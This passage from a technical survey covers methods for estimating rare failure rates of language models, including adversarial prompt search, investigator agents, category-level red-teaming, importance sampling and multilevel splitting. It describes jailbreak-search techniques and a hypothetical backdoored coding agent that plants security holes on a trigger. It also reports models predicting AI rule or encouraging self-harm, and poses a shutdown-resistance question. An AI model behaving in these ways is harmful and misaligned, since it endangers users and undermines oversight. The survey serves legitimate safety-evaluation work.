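where $F$ is the set of different failing inputs found so far. If a search finds one of the 50 bad prompts, and every prompt is equally likely, the failure rate is at least 1 in a million. The true rate is 50 times higher. For a string of gibberish, $D(x)$ is so close to zero that the limit is useless, unless someone publishes the string and people start copying it.

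The probability of the most likely failure found is therefore useful in itself, but it puts no upper limit on the failure rate, because the failures that the search missed could be more probable than the ones it found, or far more numerous.

### Rewarding likely prompts

Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, searched for prompts that are both harmful in effect and likely to occur. They borrowed the idea from adaptive stress testing, which engineers use to look for the likely ways a self-driving car or robot could fail. In their set-up, a language model called the adversary adds text to an ordinary Reddit conversation, and a second model, the defender, continues it. The adversary's reward is

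$$R = \alpha\, u(s') + \zeta\, u(a, s') + \gamma\, \frac{\log p(a \mid s)}{\mathrm{len}(a)}.$$

Here $s$ is the conversation so far, $a$ is the adversary's text and $s'$ is the defender's continuation. The function $u$ gives a safety classifier's score from 0 to 1. It is computed for the continuation alone and then for the adversary's text and the continuation together, since two harmless passages can be harmful in combination. The last term is the average log-probability per token that the defender assigns to the adversary's text. The numbers $\alpha$, $\zeta$ and $\gamma$ set the weight of each term.

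Hardy and colleagues report that their success rate against Llama-3.1 8B was 5.1 times that of earlier work, and that their prompts were 2.1 times as likely. They define likelihood as the inverse of perplexity, which is an average per token. If the 2.1 figure uses that definition, it is the average ratio for each token, so a ten-token prompt would be about 1,700 times as probable as one of the same length from earlier work.

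They also found that likely prompts led to unsafe text more often than unlikely ones did. But when they trained the adversary only to elicit unsafe text, its prompts became less likely. A search that ignores how likely prompts are can apparently miss the failures that matter most to ordinary users.

These probabilities measure how likely the defender, Llama, is to write the prompt itself. A real user may be much more or much less likely to write it. The defender also had no chat or safety training, so the success rates are weak evidence about a finished chatbot.

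### Investigator agents

Li and colleagues, from several universities and the non-profit laboratory Transluce, wanted to avoid running a new search for every behaviour. They trained one language model, the investigator, to write a prompt that would produce a given response.

Running a model on a prompt is easy, but working back from a response to a prompt is hard. The researchers therefore ran the target model on a large number of ordinary prompts, recorded its responses, and trained the investigator on the pairs in reverse. They then had the investigator write several prompts for each wanted response, and trained it to prefer those that made the response more probable. The full objective is

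$$\mathbb{E}[\log p_M(y \mid x)] + \beta_1 \,\mathbb{E}[-\log p_\theta(x \mid y)] + \beta_2\, \mathbb{E}[\log p_M(x)],$$

where $p_\theta$ is the investigator and the averages are over wanted responses and the prompts it writes for them. The first term rewards success. The second rewards variety, because without it the investigator often settled on asking the target to repeat the wanted text. The third rewards fluent prompts. To get more variety, the researchers repeated the training in rounds and penalised prompts that earlier rounds would have produced.

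In one experiment, the goals were 3,600 false claims based on common misconceptions, and the target was a chat version of Llama-3.1 8B. The investigator succeeded for 85% of the claims. In another, the goals were 3,804 descriptions of disturbed behaviour from a psychiatric manual, and the investigator succeeded for 81%.

The first result, which Li and colleagues call an "85% hallucination rate", is the proportion of goals for which the best of 25 prompts worked, not the proportion of the model's answers that were false. The later rounds of training added little to this rate, since the investigator had already reached 82% when trained only on reversed pairs.

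On a separate test with 574 harmful strings, the investigator got the target to produce 98.8% of them exactly. The published figure for a well-known gradient-guided method is 57%. The two studies used different versions of Llama and different test items, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the investigator.

### The propensity bound

Token probabilities give a useful score when the tester is looking for one specific response. For a broad behaviour such as encouraging self-harm, many different responses count as failures, and the target may produce them so rarely that an investigator never receives a reward to learn from. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann (2025) explains that Transluce solves this problem by sampling from a separate proposal model.

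*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) describes the calculation. For a prompt $x$, the tester draws a response $y$ from a proposal $q$ that shows the behaviour more readily than the target does. A judge scores the response, and the tester then corrects the score for how much less likely the target was to produce it. In the simplest case, where every response from the proposal is a failure, the result is

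$$\log \Pr(\text{failure} \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\!\left[\log \frac{p_M(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\right].$$

This holds because the average of the logarithms of several numbers is never greater than the logarithm of their average. Transluce calls the lower limit the propensity bound, or PRBO.

Suppose the proposal gives two failing responses, each half the time, and the target gives them with probabilities of 0.5% and 0.005%. They are 1/100 and 1/10,000 as likely under the target as under the proposal. Averaging the logarithms of these ratios gives a lower bound of 1 in 1,000. The true query risk is at least 0.505%, or about 1 in 200, so the bound is correct but about five times lower than that.

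A loose bound can still guide a search, because it rises whenever a new prompt makes the failing responses more likely, even if the target model has never produced one. Transluce used the bound to train investigators against versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, according to a summary of its research on 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce* page. The investigators found ordinary-seeming prompts that led models to encourage self-harm.

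The bound applies to the query risk of one prompt or, when averaged, to the investigator's prompts rather than users' prompts.

### Categories of ordinary queries

*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi et al., 2026) presents a search for categories of queries instead of single prompts. Each category is described in plain language, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." The failure rate $p_c$ over the queries in a category $c$ can lie strictly between 0 and 1, whereas a single prompt to a deterministic model has a failure rate of either 0 or 1.

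If a fraction $w_c$ of users' queries belong to the category, the failure rate over all queries is at least $w_c\,p_c$. Suppose a model fails on 30% of the queries in a category that makes up 1 in 100,000 user queries. A service with ten million queries a day would receive about 100 such queries and fail on about 30. Rahn and colleagues note that a large category with a low failure rate can matter as much as a small one with a high rate.

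To make realistic categories, they collected 1.4 million public queries and had a language model describe each with ten attributes. They trained one model to write categories and another to write queries within a category. For each of 12 principles, such as "The assistant should not be sexist", they trained a model to score how badly a response broke it.

They tested two ways of searching. Category-Level RL (CRL) uses reinforcement learning to train the category writer to produce higher-scoring categories. Query-Category Iteration (QCI) keeps the five worst responses found so far and has a language model describe what the queries that produced them have in common. It then tries new queries that match only part of that description, which helps identify the attributes responsible for the bad responses.

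Each run of an algorithm used 102,400 queries to the target. The baseline spent the same number on randomly chosen categories. For the principle that an assistant shouldn't threaten humanity or favour rule by AI, the best categories had these average scores, where higher is worse:

| Target model | Random categories | CRL | QCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.87 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.88 | 11.4 | 9.88 |
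| Qwen3 30B | 1.52 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |

Both algorithms clearly beat random choice, and QCI needed fewer queries to find a bad category. The scores have no natural unit, though, and can't be read as failure rates.

Many of the categories were harmless requests, because the researchers could filter out queries that openly asked for bad behaviour. Llama often predicted that AI would rule humanity when asked in Chinese for a timeline of the distant future. GPT-4.1 Mini recommended illegal weapons in lists of items for surviving prison. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about its childhood in China when asked for an essay about the Spring Festival. Rahn and colleagues suspect failures like these come from accidental associations in the training data between a topic, a language and a format.

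A developer could measure the failure rate of a category like these by drawing new queries from it and counting the failures. The queries must be new because a category can score badly by chance. With 16 queries per category, the random baseline can try 6,400 categories. If the model failed on 10% of queries in every category, about 21 categories would still show six or more failures. A tester who picked the worst category and reused its 16 queries to estimate the failure rate would report at least 37.5%. Statisticians call this circular analysis. *Propensity Inference*, a study by Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues of the conditions that lead models to take unsanctioned actions, includes explicit measures against it.

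Testers have to get the share $w_c$ from real usage, and the model that writes the queries may phrase them differently from future users. A narrower description often has a higher failure rate but covers fewer queries, so testers face the reference class problem again when they decide how many attributes to include.

### Building tests from a model's mistakes

Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, also produce descriptions, but they start from an existing benchmark. A profiling model reads the target's right and wrong answers, proposes a possible weakness, and writes new questions to test for it. The program keeps the questions that the target gets wrong and groups them into "tasks", each with a plain-language description.

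They found hundreds of such tasks across five models, in areas including legal reasoning, forecasting and online harassment. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave inconsistent forecasts because it tied progress in quantum computing too closely to progress in general AI, and o3-mini was more likely to accept a false claim when the prompt repeated it. When the profiler could read the target's written reasoning, it wrote harder legal questions, but this generally didn't help it find false beliefs. Questions written to make a strong model fail usually made weaker models fail too.

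The grouping step uses only wrong answers, so a task description doesn't show how often the target gets such questions right. To measure that, a tester would again need fresh questions that fit the description, including ones the target answers correctly.

### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failures is good evidence of safety only if it would probably have found one if any existed. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain flaw. Finding nothing lowers that chance to about 17% if the search would detect the flaw 80% of the time, but only to about 49% if it would detect the flaw 5% of the time.

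Data from Li and colleagues show that the result of a search can depend heavily on the investigator's initial training data. They took prompts that investigators had written against Llama-3.1 8B and tried them on other models. Prompts from an investigator first trained on real conversations, which may include attacks written by people, succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 26% of 50 harmful requests, while prompts from one first trained on synthetic conversations succeeded on none. A team that had only the second investigator would have recorded no failures, although the model fails on at least 13 of the requests.

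A weak search can also distort comparisons between models. Anthropic's Bloom tool generates test scenarios for a chosen behaviour and reports an elicitation rate, the proportion of runs in which the behaviour's presence scores at least 7 out of 10. This is a failure rate over the scenarios it generates. *BLOOM-WILT* strengthened the search by letting the auditing model revise its approach after each round and by steering the target's sampling towards relevant responses. The stronger search beat the original auditor in 30 of 32 combinations of four models and eight behaviours, and the models' safety ranking changed. For encouragement of self-harm by one small Qwen model, the average score rose from 51% to 100%.

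Researchers can test a search on planted flaws to find out what it would detect. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes auditing games, in which one team trains a model with a known flaw and another tries to uncover it. People can't replay a game once they know the answer, so the researchers built AI agents that can repeat the audit many times, which makes it possible to measure a detection rate. That rate may not carry over to unknown flaws, because a flaw planted on purpose may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

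### Why full access may not be enough

Suppose a coding agent writes sound code in every test but would insert a security hole if the prompt showed it was working for one particular company. The tester has the weights and wants to find the text that triggers the behaviour. The tester can easily check a candidate by running the agent on it and reading the code. In a sense the tester already has the answer, because the weights determine what the agent would do for every possible prompt.

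Extracting it is hard partly because a network's calculation runs from prompt to response, and there is no simple way to run it backwards. Even in Wu and Hilton's small models, a trigger of five particular tokens is one of about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ possibilities. At a billion attempts per second, trying them all would take about eight million years. A gradient search can be much faster if each correct token raises the score. If four correct tokens out of five have no effect, the gradient gives no hint of the right direction. (Some triggers may be impossible for any practical search to find.)

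Researchers can instead try altering a model's activations, the intermediate numbers in its calculation, until the bad behaviour appears. But they still have to find a text that produces those activations. Such a text might not exist, or it might look nothing like what the model would receive in use.

The opposite problem is that a search with few enough constraints can make almost any language model produce almost any short text. A string found this way shows that someone can force the failure, but not that the model was disposed to misbehave in some untested situation. Testers looking for such a disposition need a definition of a bad context that excludes forced ones, and a good definition is hard to write. Hardy and colleagues require the text to be likely, which excludes most gibberish but would also exclude a secret password that someone had trained the model to obey.

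## Estimating failure rates over inputs

Importance sampling can turn an adversarial search into an estimate of the failure rate. The tester draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are common, then weights each failure to correct for the change in its probability.

### Weighting each failure

Let $q(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ under the proposal, the substitute distribution that supplies the test inputs. With $D$ as the input distribution and $C(M(x))$ equal to 1 for a failure, as before, the failure rate is the sum of $D(x)\,C(M(x))$ over all inputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by $q(x)$ leaves the sum unchanged:

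$$\sum_x D(x)\,C(M(x)) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{D(x)}{q(x)}\,C(M(x)).$$

The right-hand side is an average over draws from the proposal, so the tester can estimate it by drawing $n$ inputs from $q$, running the model on each, adding up $D(x)/q(x)$ for the inputs that fail, and dividing by $n$. A failing input that the proposal makes a thousand times more common counts as a thousandth of a failure. Most papers write $p$ instead of $D$ for the original distribution, so they write the weight as $p/q$.

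The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, as long as the proposal gives some probability to every failing input that $D$ can produce. The tester also has to calculate the ratio of $D(x)$ to $q(x)$, but nobody can calculate $D(x)$ exactly for real user queries. For future work, Wu and Hilton suggest using a separate generative model to define $D$. A language model would work because the tester can calculate the probability of any text it writes.

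Suppose that a model fails on prompts containing certain dates, and that these prompts have a total probability of 1 in a million. A proposal produces them half the time, in the same proportions as $D$. Each date failure then has a weight of

$$\frac{0.000001}{0.5} = 0.000002,$$

or 2 in a million. In 1,000 draws, the tester sees about 500 failures. Their weights add up to 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 1 in a million. The typical error is about 3%. Naive sampling would need about a billion draws to be that precise.

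The ideal proposal would draw only failing inputs, in proportion to $D(x)$. Every draw would then have a weight equal to the failure rate, so a single draw would give the exact answer. But to build this proposal, the tester would already have to know which inputs fail and their total probability, so practical methods approximate it.

### Failures the proposal misses

Suppose the same model also fails on prompts that mention an obsolete currency, and these have a total probability of 1 in 100,000. The true failure rate is then 11 in a million. But the tester built the proposal around dates, so it produces a currency failure only once in 10 million draws. Each currency failure has a weight of 100.

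In 9,999 out of 10,000 runs of 1,000 draws, the tester sees no currency failures and reports a rate of about 1 in a million, which is 11 times too low. In the remaining run, one failure with a weight of 100 raises the estimate to about 10%, which is roughly 9,000 times too high. The estimator is still unbiased because the average over all runs equals the true rate, but almost no single run produces an estimate close to it.

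In a typical run, the importance sampler's estimate would be wrong, and the tester would see no sign of this. The date failures all have the same weight, so the usual calculation still gives an error of about 3%. A tester who drew 1,000 inputs naively would have seen no failures and known that this was weak evidence.

A defensive mixture, which draws a share $\lambda$ of the test inputs from $D$ itself, limits the weights. It gives every input a probability of at least $\lambda D(x)$, so no weight can exceed $1/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a currency failure has a weight of about 9 instead of 100, so finding one by chance distorts the estimate less. The tester is still unlikely to find one, since a 95% chance of doing so takes about 2.75 million draws from the mixture, compared with about 300,000 from $D$ alone.

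Because the weights have a maximum, a tester can also calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the Norwegian certification company DNV, describes such a procedure for robots, drones and vehicles. The tester first uses a statistical model called a Gaussian process to estimate the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, running each new test where the result should be most informative. The tester then samples from a defensive mixture that favours the suspected failure region, weights the failures, and computes a bound that holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%.

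DNV applied the procedure to a car with adaptive cruise control and to a drone that had to stay within a range of heights. For the car, a simplified model had classified a set of starting conditions as safe, and a more realistic simulation showed failures concentrated near the edge of that set. DNV reports that, compared with naive sampling, the bounds were tighter for the drone and converged faster for the car. The bounds depend on the simulator resembling the real system and on the assumed operating conditions being right.

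Targeted tests do little to rule out failures in places nobody suspected. If 90% of 3,000 tests come from the targeted proposal, only 300 come from $D$. By the failure-free test bound, 300 tests without a failure can exclude an unsuspected failure region only if its probability is above about 1%, whereas 3,000 tests from $D$ could exclude one above 0.1%. A bound that assumes nothing about where failures lie has to allow for the unsuspected regions that the 300 tests can't exclude.

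### Wu and Hilton's rare tokens

To compare estimation methods, researchers need rare failures whose true rates they know. Wu and Hilton got them by studying very simple failures in three very small language models, which had 1, 2 and 4 layers (a layer is one round of processing, and large models have dozens). Each model read a short text and chose one next token by greedy decoding. It failed if it chose a particular target token.

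The experiments used eight input distributions. Some produced hexadecimal characters, pieces of Python code, English words or Spanish words. Another produced capital letters and punctuation after "He screamed:" or "She screamed:". Each text had between 21 and 34 tokens, all drawn independently. This makes the probability of a text, $D(x)$, easy to calculate as the product of its token probabilities, but the texts are mostly gibberish.

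For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran the model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random texts and counted how often it chose each token. They then picked 256 target tokens with rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, or all of them if there were fewer. Each estimation method could use about $2^{16}$ (65,536) runs of the model. Even the most common target would appear less than once on average in that many naive samples.

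Both of their importance samplers use gradients to find texts that favour the target token. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, or ITGIS, continues to draw each token independently but changes the probabilities. For token $x_i$ in position $i$, the proposal is

$$q_i(x_i) \propto D_i(x_i)\,e^{s_i(x_i)/T},$$

where $s_i(x_i)$ estimates how much that token raises the target's logit, on average over the rest of the text, and $T$ sets how strongly the proposal favours high-scoring tokens. The program draws a batch of 256 texts, uses the gradients to update the scores, and draws the next batch from the new proposal. It does this 256 times and averages the estimates.

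ITGIS can't represent combinations. If the model chooses the target only when the last two tokens match, no single token looks especially helpful. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling, or MHIS, therefore scores the whole text by the target's logit $z_t(x)$:

$$q(x) \propto D(x)\,e^{z_t(x)/T}.$$

The program cannot easily sample from this distribution directly, so it takes a random walk through possible texts. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit texts in proportion to $q(x)$. Wu and Hilton adapted the method for proposing replacements from a gradient-guided search for jailbreaks. They note that any red-teaming method can in principle become an importance sampler if the tester can compute the weights.

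### Quadratic logit decomposition

An importance sampler returns zero if it never finds a failing input. Wu and Hilton also wanted a method that could give a positive estimate without finding a failing input. Their method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), uses the activation vector from which the model computes its logits. This vector has 512 numbers for each text.

QLD splits each vector into two parts, one along a chosen direction and one containing everything else. It then recombines the parts from different texts as if they were independent. From $n$ real vectors this gives $n^2$ synthetic ones, and the estimate is the share of synthetic vectors that lead the model to choose the target token:

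$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\#\{(i,j) : a_i + b_j \text{ leads to the target}\},$$

where $a_i$ is the part of vector $i$ along the chosen direction and $b_j$ is the rest of vector $j$.

Suppose the target appears only when both parts take unusual values, each of which occurs once in 10,000 texts. If the parts are independent, both values occur together once in 100 million texts, so 65,536 samples would almost certainly contain no example. But they would contain about 6.5 unusual values of each part. Pairing every first part with every second part gives about 43 combinations that lead to the target, out of 4.3 billion, which is the correct rate of 1 in 100 million. The program can count the successful pairs by sorting, without listing all 4.3 billion.

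If the two unusual values never occur in the same text, the true rate is zero, but QLD still estimates 1 in 100 million. The program first rescales the vectors to make the two parts uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other. QLD also has less advantage over naive sampling when the outcome depends mostly on one part, and none when it depends on only one. Wu and Hilton therefore chose the direction of the shortest vector, in the rescaled coordinates, that makes the model choose the target. When they gave QLD far more samples than its budget, its accuracy improved and then levelled off below that of the importance samplers. They concluded that the independence assumption was the main limit.

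They also tried a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit and uses the curve to estimate the probability that the gap reaches zero.

### The ranking of the methods

Ordinary squared error is a poor way to compare estimates of tiny probabilities, because an estimate of 1 in a million for a rate of 1 in a billion has an error of only about 0.000001. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends on the ratio of the true rate $p$ to the estimate $\hat p$:

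$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

A perfect estimate has a loss of 0. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so before scoring they adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the known rates of other tokens. The average losses over the eight distributions were:

| Model | Best constant guess | Bell curve | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
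|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Both importance samplers beat QLD, and QLD beat the bell-curve method. The constant guess stands in for naive sampling, which can't distinguish between these tokens. ITGIS did best on the smallest model and MHIS did best on the larger two, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

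None of the methods was very accurate. On the 4-layer model, the average loss of MHIS equals the loss from overestimating the probability of every token by a factor of about 11, compared with about 36 for the constant guess. Results also varied with the kind of text. On the same model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 for texts of the form "A for … R for … C for …" and 2.30 for strings of capitalised words from Python code.

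Wu and Hilton remained interested in methods like QLD because search can fail completely on some problems. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a scrambling function used in cryptography. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a given output, so an importance sampler's estimate would be zero. But we can still estimate the probability of that output by treating the function's outputs as random.

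The experiment is simple, which limits what it implies for real systems. A developer who feared one token could block it, and the serious failures of chatbots and agents usually involve long responses or many actions. Tokens in real prompts also aren't drawn independently.

### Multilevel splitting

An importance sampler needs a proposal that already reaches the failures. Multilevel splitting approaches them in stages. The tester gives each input a score $s(x)$ for how close it comes to failing, and sets rising thresholds $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_k$, where a score of $L_k$ or more means an actual failure. Any input that passes one threshold has also passed all the lower ones, so

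$$\Pr(s \ge L_k) = \Pr(s \ge L_1)\prod_{j=2}^{k}\Pr(s \ge L_j \mid s \ge L_{j-1}).$$

If each factor is 1 in 10, nine of them multiply to 1 in a billion.

The tester draws 1,000 inputs from $D$ and keeps the 100 with the highest scores. The lowest score among the 100 becomes $L_1$. The tester copies these 100 inputs until there are 1,000 again and makes random changes to each copy, rejecting any change that would lower its score below $L_1$. An acceptance rule like the one in MHIS keeps the new inputs in the proportions they have under $D$. The tester then keeps the 100 highest-scoring inputs, sets $L_2$, and continues. If reaching the ninth threshold counts as a failure, the estimated rate is $0.1^9$. This takes about 9,000 inputs, plus any extra runs for the random changes, whereas naive sampling would need a billion runs on average to see one failure.

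Errors build up over the stages. If the 1,000 inputs at each stage were independent, each factor would have a typical error of about 9.5%, and the product of all nine factors would have a typical error of about 28%. The actual error is larger because many inputs are altered copies of the same survivor.

Splitting can also miss failures, because it needs a score that rises as prompts get closer to failing. If the score measures closeness to the date failures, the prompts that survive the early stages will be about dates, and the later stages are unlikely to reach the currency failures. Like a gradient search, splitting doesn't help if a model misbehaves only on an exact password.

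### Splitting in activation space

Researchers had already used multilevel splitting on image classifiers, where a program can change an input by tiny amounts. Text is harder, because the smallest possible change replaces a whole token. Parulekar and Liu (2026) avoided this problem in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* by changing the model's activations instead of its input. They tested their method, GA-AMLS (Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting), on the models and target tokens of Wu and Hilton.

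GA-AMLS starts with 2,000 activation vectors from real inputs. It scores each vector by the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the model outputs the target when the score is above zero. At each stage, it keeps the highest-scoring 40% of the vectors, copies them, and moves each copy in 900 small random steps that also push it slightly towards typical activations. Keeping 40% per stage, it needs about 23 stages to estimate a rate of 1 in a billion.

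The random steps require a formula for the probability of each vector, and nobody has an exact one. Parulekar and Liu used an approximate distribution that makes extreme values more common than a bell curve would. GA-AMLS therefore estimates the failure rate under this approximation. In a check on 12 target tokens with hexadecimal inputs, the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low for 11 tokens with a bell curve, for one token with their distribution, and for none with a distribution that has even more extreme values. Some of the vectors the program reaches may also not correspond to any possible text.

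Parulekar and Liu also replaced the loss. They objected that adjusting the estimates with known true rates, as Wu and Hilton had done, isn't possible in practice, since the true rates are what the tester wants to find out. Their Shifted-Power Bregman loss is finite even for an estimate of zero:

$$p^{\alpha-2}\int_{p}^{\hat p}(t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite, and the factor in front makes the same relative error count about equally for common and rare tokens. The number $\alpha$ sets the relative cost of guessing too low. At $\alpha = 1.5$, a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate have nearly the same loss. At $\alpha = 2$, the underestimate has nearly five times the loss of the overestimate, and with $\varepsilon = 0$ the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss. (An optional extra factor gives more weight to the rarest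 tokens.)

| Model | $\alpha$ | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 1.5 | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 layers | 1.5 | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers | 1.5 | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 layer | 2 | 312,000 | 83,800 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 2 | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,020 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 2 | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,550 |

GA-AMLS had the lowest loss when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, although it barely beat QLD on the 2-layer model. When underestimates were penalized more, QLD did far better because its errors tend to be overestimates. QLD is therefore the better choice here for a tester who would rather have false alarms than miss a danger, even though its estimates are less accurate overall.

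The importance samplers, which had come first in the original study, now came last. They often find no text that produces the target and return zero, and the new scoring doesn't adjust those zeros. At $\alpha = 1.5$, a zero estimate for a token with a true rate of 1 in 10 million has a loss of about 330. That penalty depends heavily on $\varepsilon$, so the size of their deficit is partly a result of how Parulekar and Liu set up the loss. The comparison between QLD and GA-AMLS hardly changed when they varied $\varepsilon$. They had also fixed a bug in the published code for QLD, which improved its results. (Wu and Hilton had mentioned minor bugs in the same routine but didn't expect them to matter.)

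GA-AMLS's advantage over QLD is less certain than it appears in the table, because the "true" rates are themselves estimates. A token with a rate of 1 in a billion would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured rate has a typical error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out the tokens with the fewest appearances, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat QLD at $\alpha = 1.5$, and its remaining advantage was mostly on the rarest of the tokens they kept. GA-AMLS is also slow, taking about 408 seconds per token on the 2-layer model, compared with 132 for MHIS, 72 for ITGIS and 1.3 for QLD.

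### Failures that cluster on a few numbers

Importance sampling can be simpler when the inputs have a known structure. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used school mathematics problems with interchangeable names and numbers. Each of nine templates had about 100,000 versions, all equally probable. ("Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or 1 failure in 100,000.)

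The models sampled their answers randomly, so the researchers took a majority vote over several answers to each version of a problem, up to 24 for one model, and counted a wrong or tied vote as a failure. Their failure rate is therefore a probability over both the versions of a problem and the sampled answers. Voting removes most random errors and leaves the versions that a model repeatedly gets wrong.

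These failures were highly concentrated on inputs with particular numbers. In a template about coffee, 86% of the failures of Qwen2.5-Math-7B involved a sugar-to-water ratio whose second number was 1, which led the model to convert cups to teaspoons unnecessarily. In a template about juggling, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. In another template, 81% of the failures of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite involved the number 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

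Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find the values that made failure more likely. The program starts with all versions equally probable, tests a batch, and makes the names and numbers from the versions that failed more common in the next batch. After ten rounds, it mixes the resulting proposal distribution with the original one to guard against missed failures, and estimates the failure rate by importance sampling.

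The program's largest saving was for Gemini on the template with the number 35, where it needed 156 times fewer test questions than naive sampling for an equally precise estimate, using votes over 16 answers. With votes over four answers on the same template, it saved almost nothing. No other combination of model and template reduced the number of questions by more than a factor of about 17, and many reduced it by less than a factor of five.

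Even these figures are somewhat optimistic. Kim and colleagues knew the true rates because they had already run every version of each problem and stored the answers. They considered only settings in which 98% to 100% of the 99% confidence intervals contained the true rate, and reported the most efficient of these. A tester with a new model couldn't choose settings this way because they wouldn't know the true rates.

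The program also learns only from failures it has already found. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten rounds of 1,000 questions would contain no failures about 90% of the time, and the proposal would never change. The researchers used up to 100,000 questions per round. A score for near misses, like the one in multilevel splitting, might help the program get started, but there is no obvious score of this kind for wrong answers to arithmetic problems.

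The measurements distinguished models that would look equally good on an ordinary test. On one template, with each output decided by a vote over 16 answers, the failure rate was 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen. All three rates are far above the five-nines level of 0.001%.

### Rates over computer-generated prompts

Most companies that sell access to a large model don't reveal its weights or activations. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) therefore developed RareTrap, a splitting method that uses only the model's responses. They looked for two expensive faults: responses of at least 20,000 tokens, and responses that repeat themselves almost completely. Both have a natural score, since a program can measure the length or repetitiveness of any response.

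RareTrap also needs prompts it can change slightly. It draws 200 random numbers from a bell curve and uses a fixed formula to turn them into 40 points among the token vectors of a surrogate model. It then replaces each point with the nearest token and sends the resulting text to the model under test. A small change in the random numbers usually produces a similar prompt.

Eshra and colleagues used greedy decoding for the ten open models, so those models' failure probabilities are only over the random numbers that generate the prompt. They used the providers' default sampling for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the probabilities for these two models also include the randomness of the response.

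One test of Qwen3-14B shows the calculation. The program started with 1,000 prompts and kept the 100 most repetitive responses at each stage, replacing the rest with 900 new ones. After three steps of 1 in 10, 41% of the prompts led to nearly complete repetition. The estimated rate was

$$0.1^3 \times 0.41 = 0.00041,$$

or about 4 in 10,000, after 3,700 runs. Many of the faults weren't rare at all. In 16 of 40 tests on open models, at least 10% of the first 200 prompts caused the fault, so the program didn't need splitting.

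Across all the tests, changing the surrogate, and with it the input distribution, altered the estimate by up to about a hundredfold. For Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated rate of very long responses was 54.5% when the model served as its own surrogate and 0.93% when a small Qwen model did. By keeping the surrogate the same, a developer can compare models on the same prompts. With the small Qwen surrogate, the estimated rates of very long responses were 0.39% for Qwen3-14B, 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 100% for Phi-4-reasoning, which exceeded the length limit on all 200 initial prompts.

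Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that these rates don't predict how often customers will run into the faults, because the prompts are strings of tokens that no user is likely to send. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The estimated rate of very long responses from Claude, about 3 in 10,000 at its high reasoning setting, is therefore for the model and the filter combined.

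Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with naive sampling in four settings, running RareTrap five times in each. In every setting, RareTrap's average estimate fell within the 95% interval from naive sampling. This check is possible only for rates that naive sampling can measure, and Eshra and colleagues make no claim about the accuracy of estimates for much rarer faults.

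## Forced-choice questions and forecasts from small tests

Importance sampling and splitting usually have to make a model fail before they give a useful estimate. When the failure is choosing a particular answer from a short list, a tester can skip that step, because a single run gives the probability of every answer on the list, including answers too rare to appear in any practical number of samples. With these probabilities from a thousand prompts, a tester can also try to forecast the worst result from a million.

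### Reading a choice without sampling

A forced-choice question describes a situation and lists the allowed answers, for example (A) resist a shutdown or (B) accept it. The prompt ends where the answer letter should come, so the tester reads the probabilities of "A" and "B" from the model's next-token probabilities, without sampling any answers.

The margin is the gap between the logits of the two letters:

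$$d = z_{\text{misaligned}} - z_{\text{aligned}}.$$

If the two letters are the only answers allowed, the probability of the misaligned one at a temperature of 1 is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

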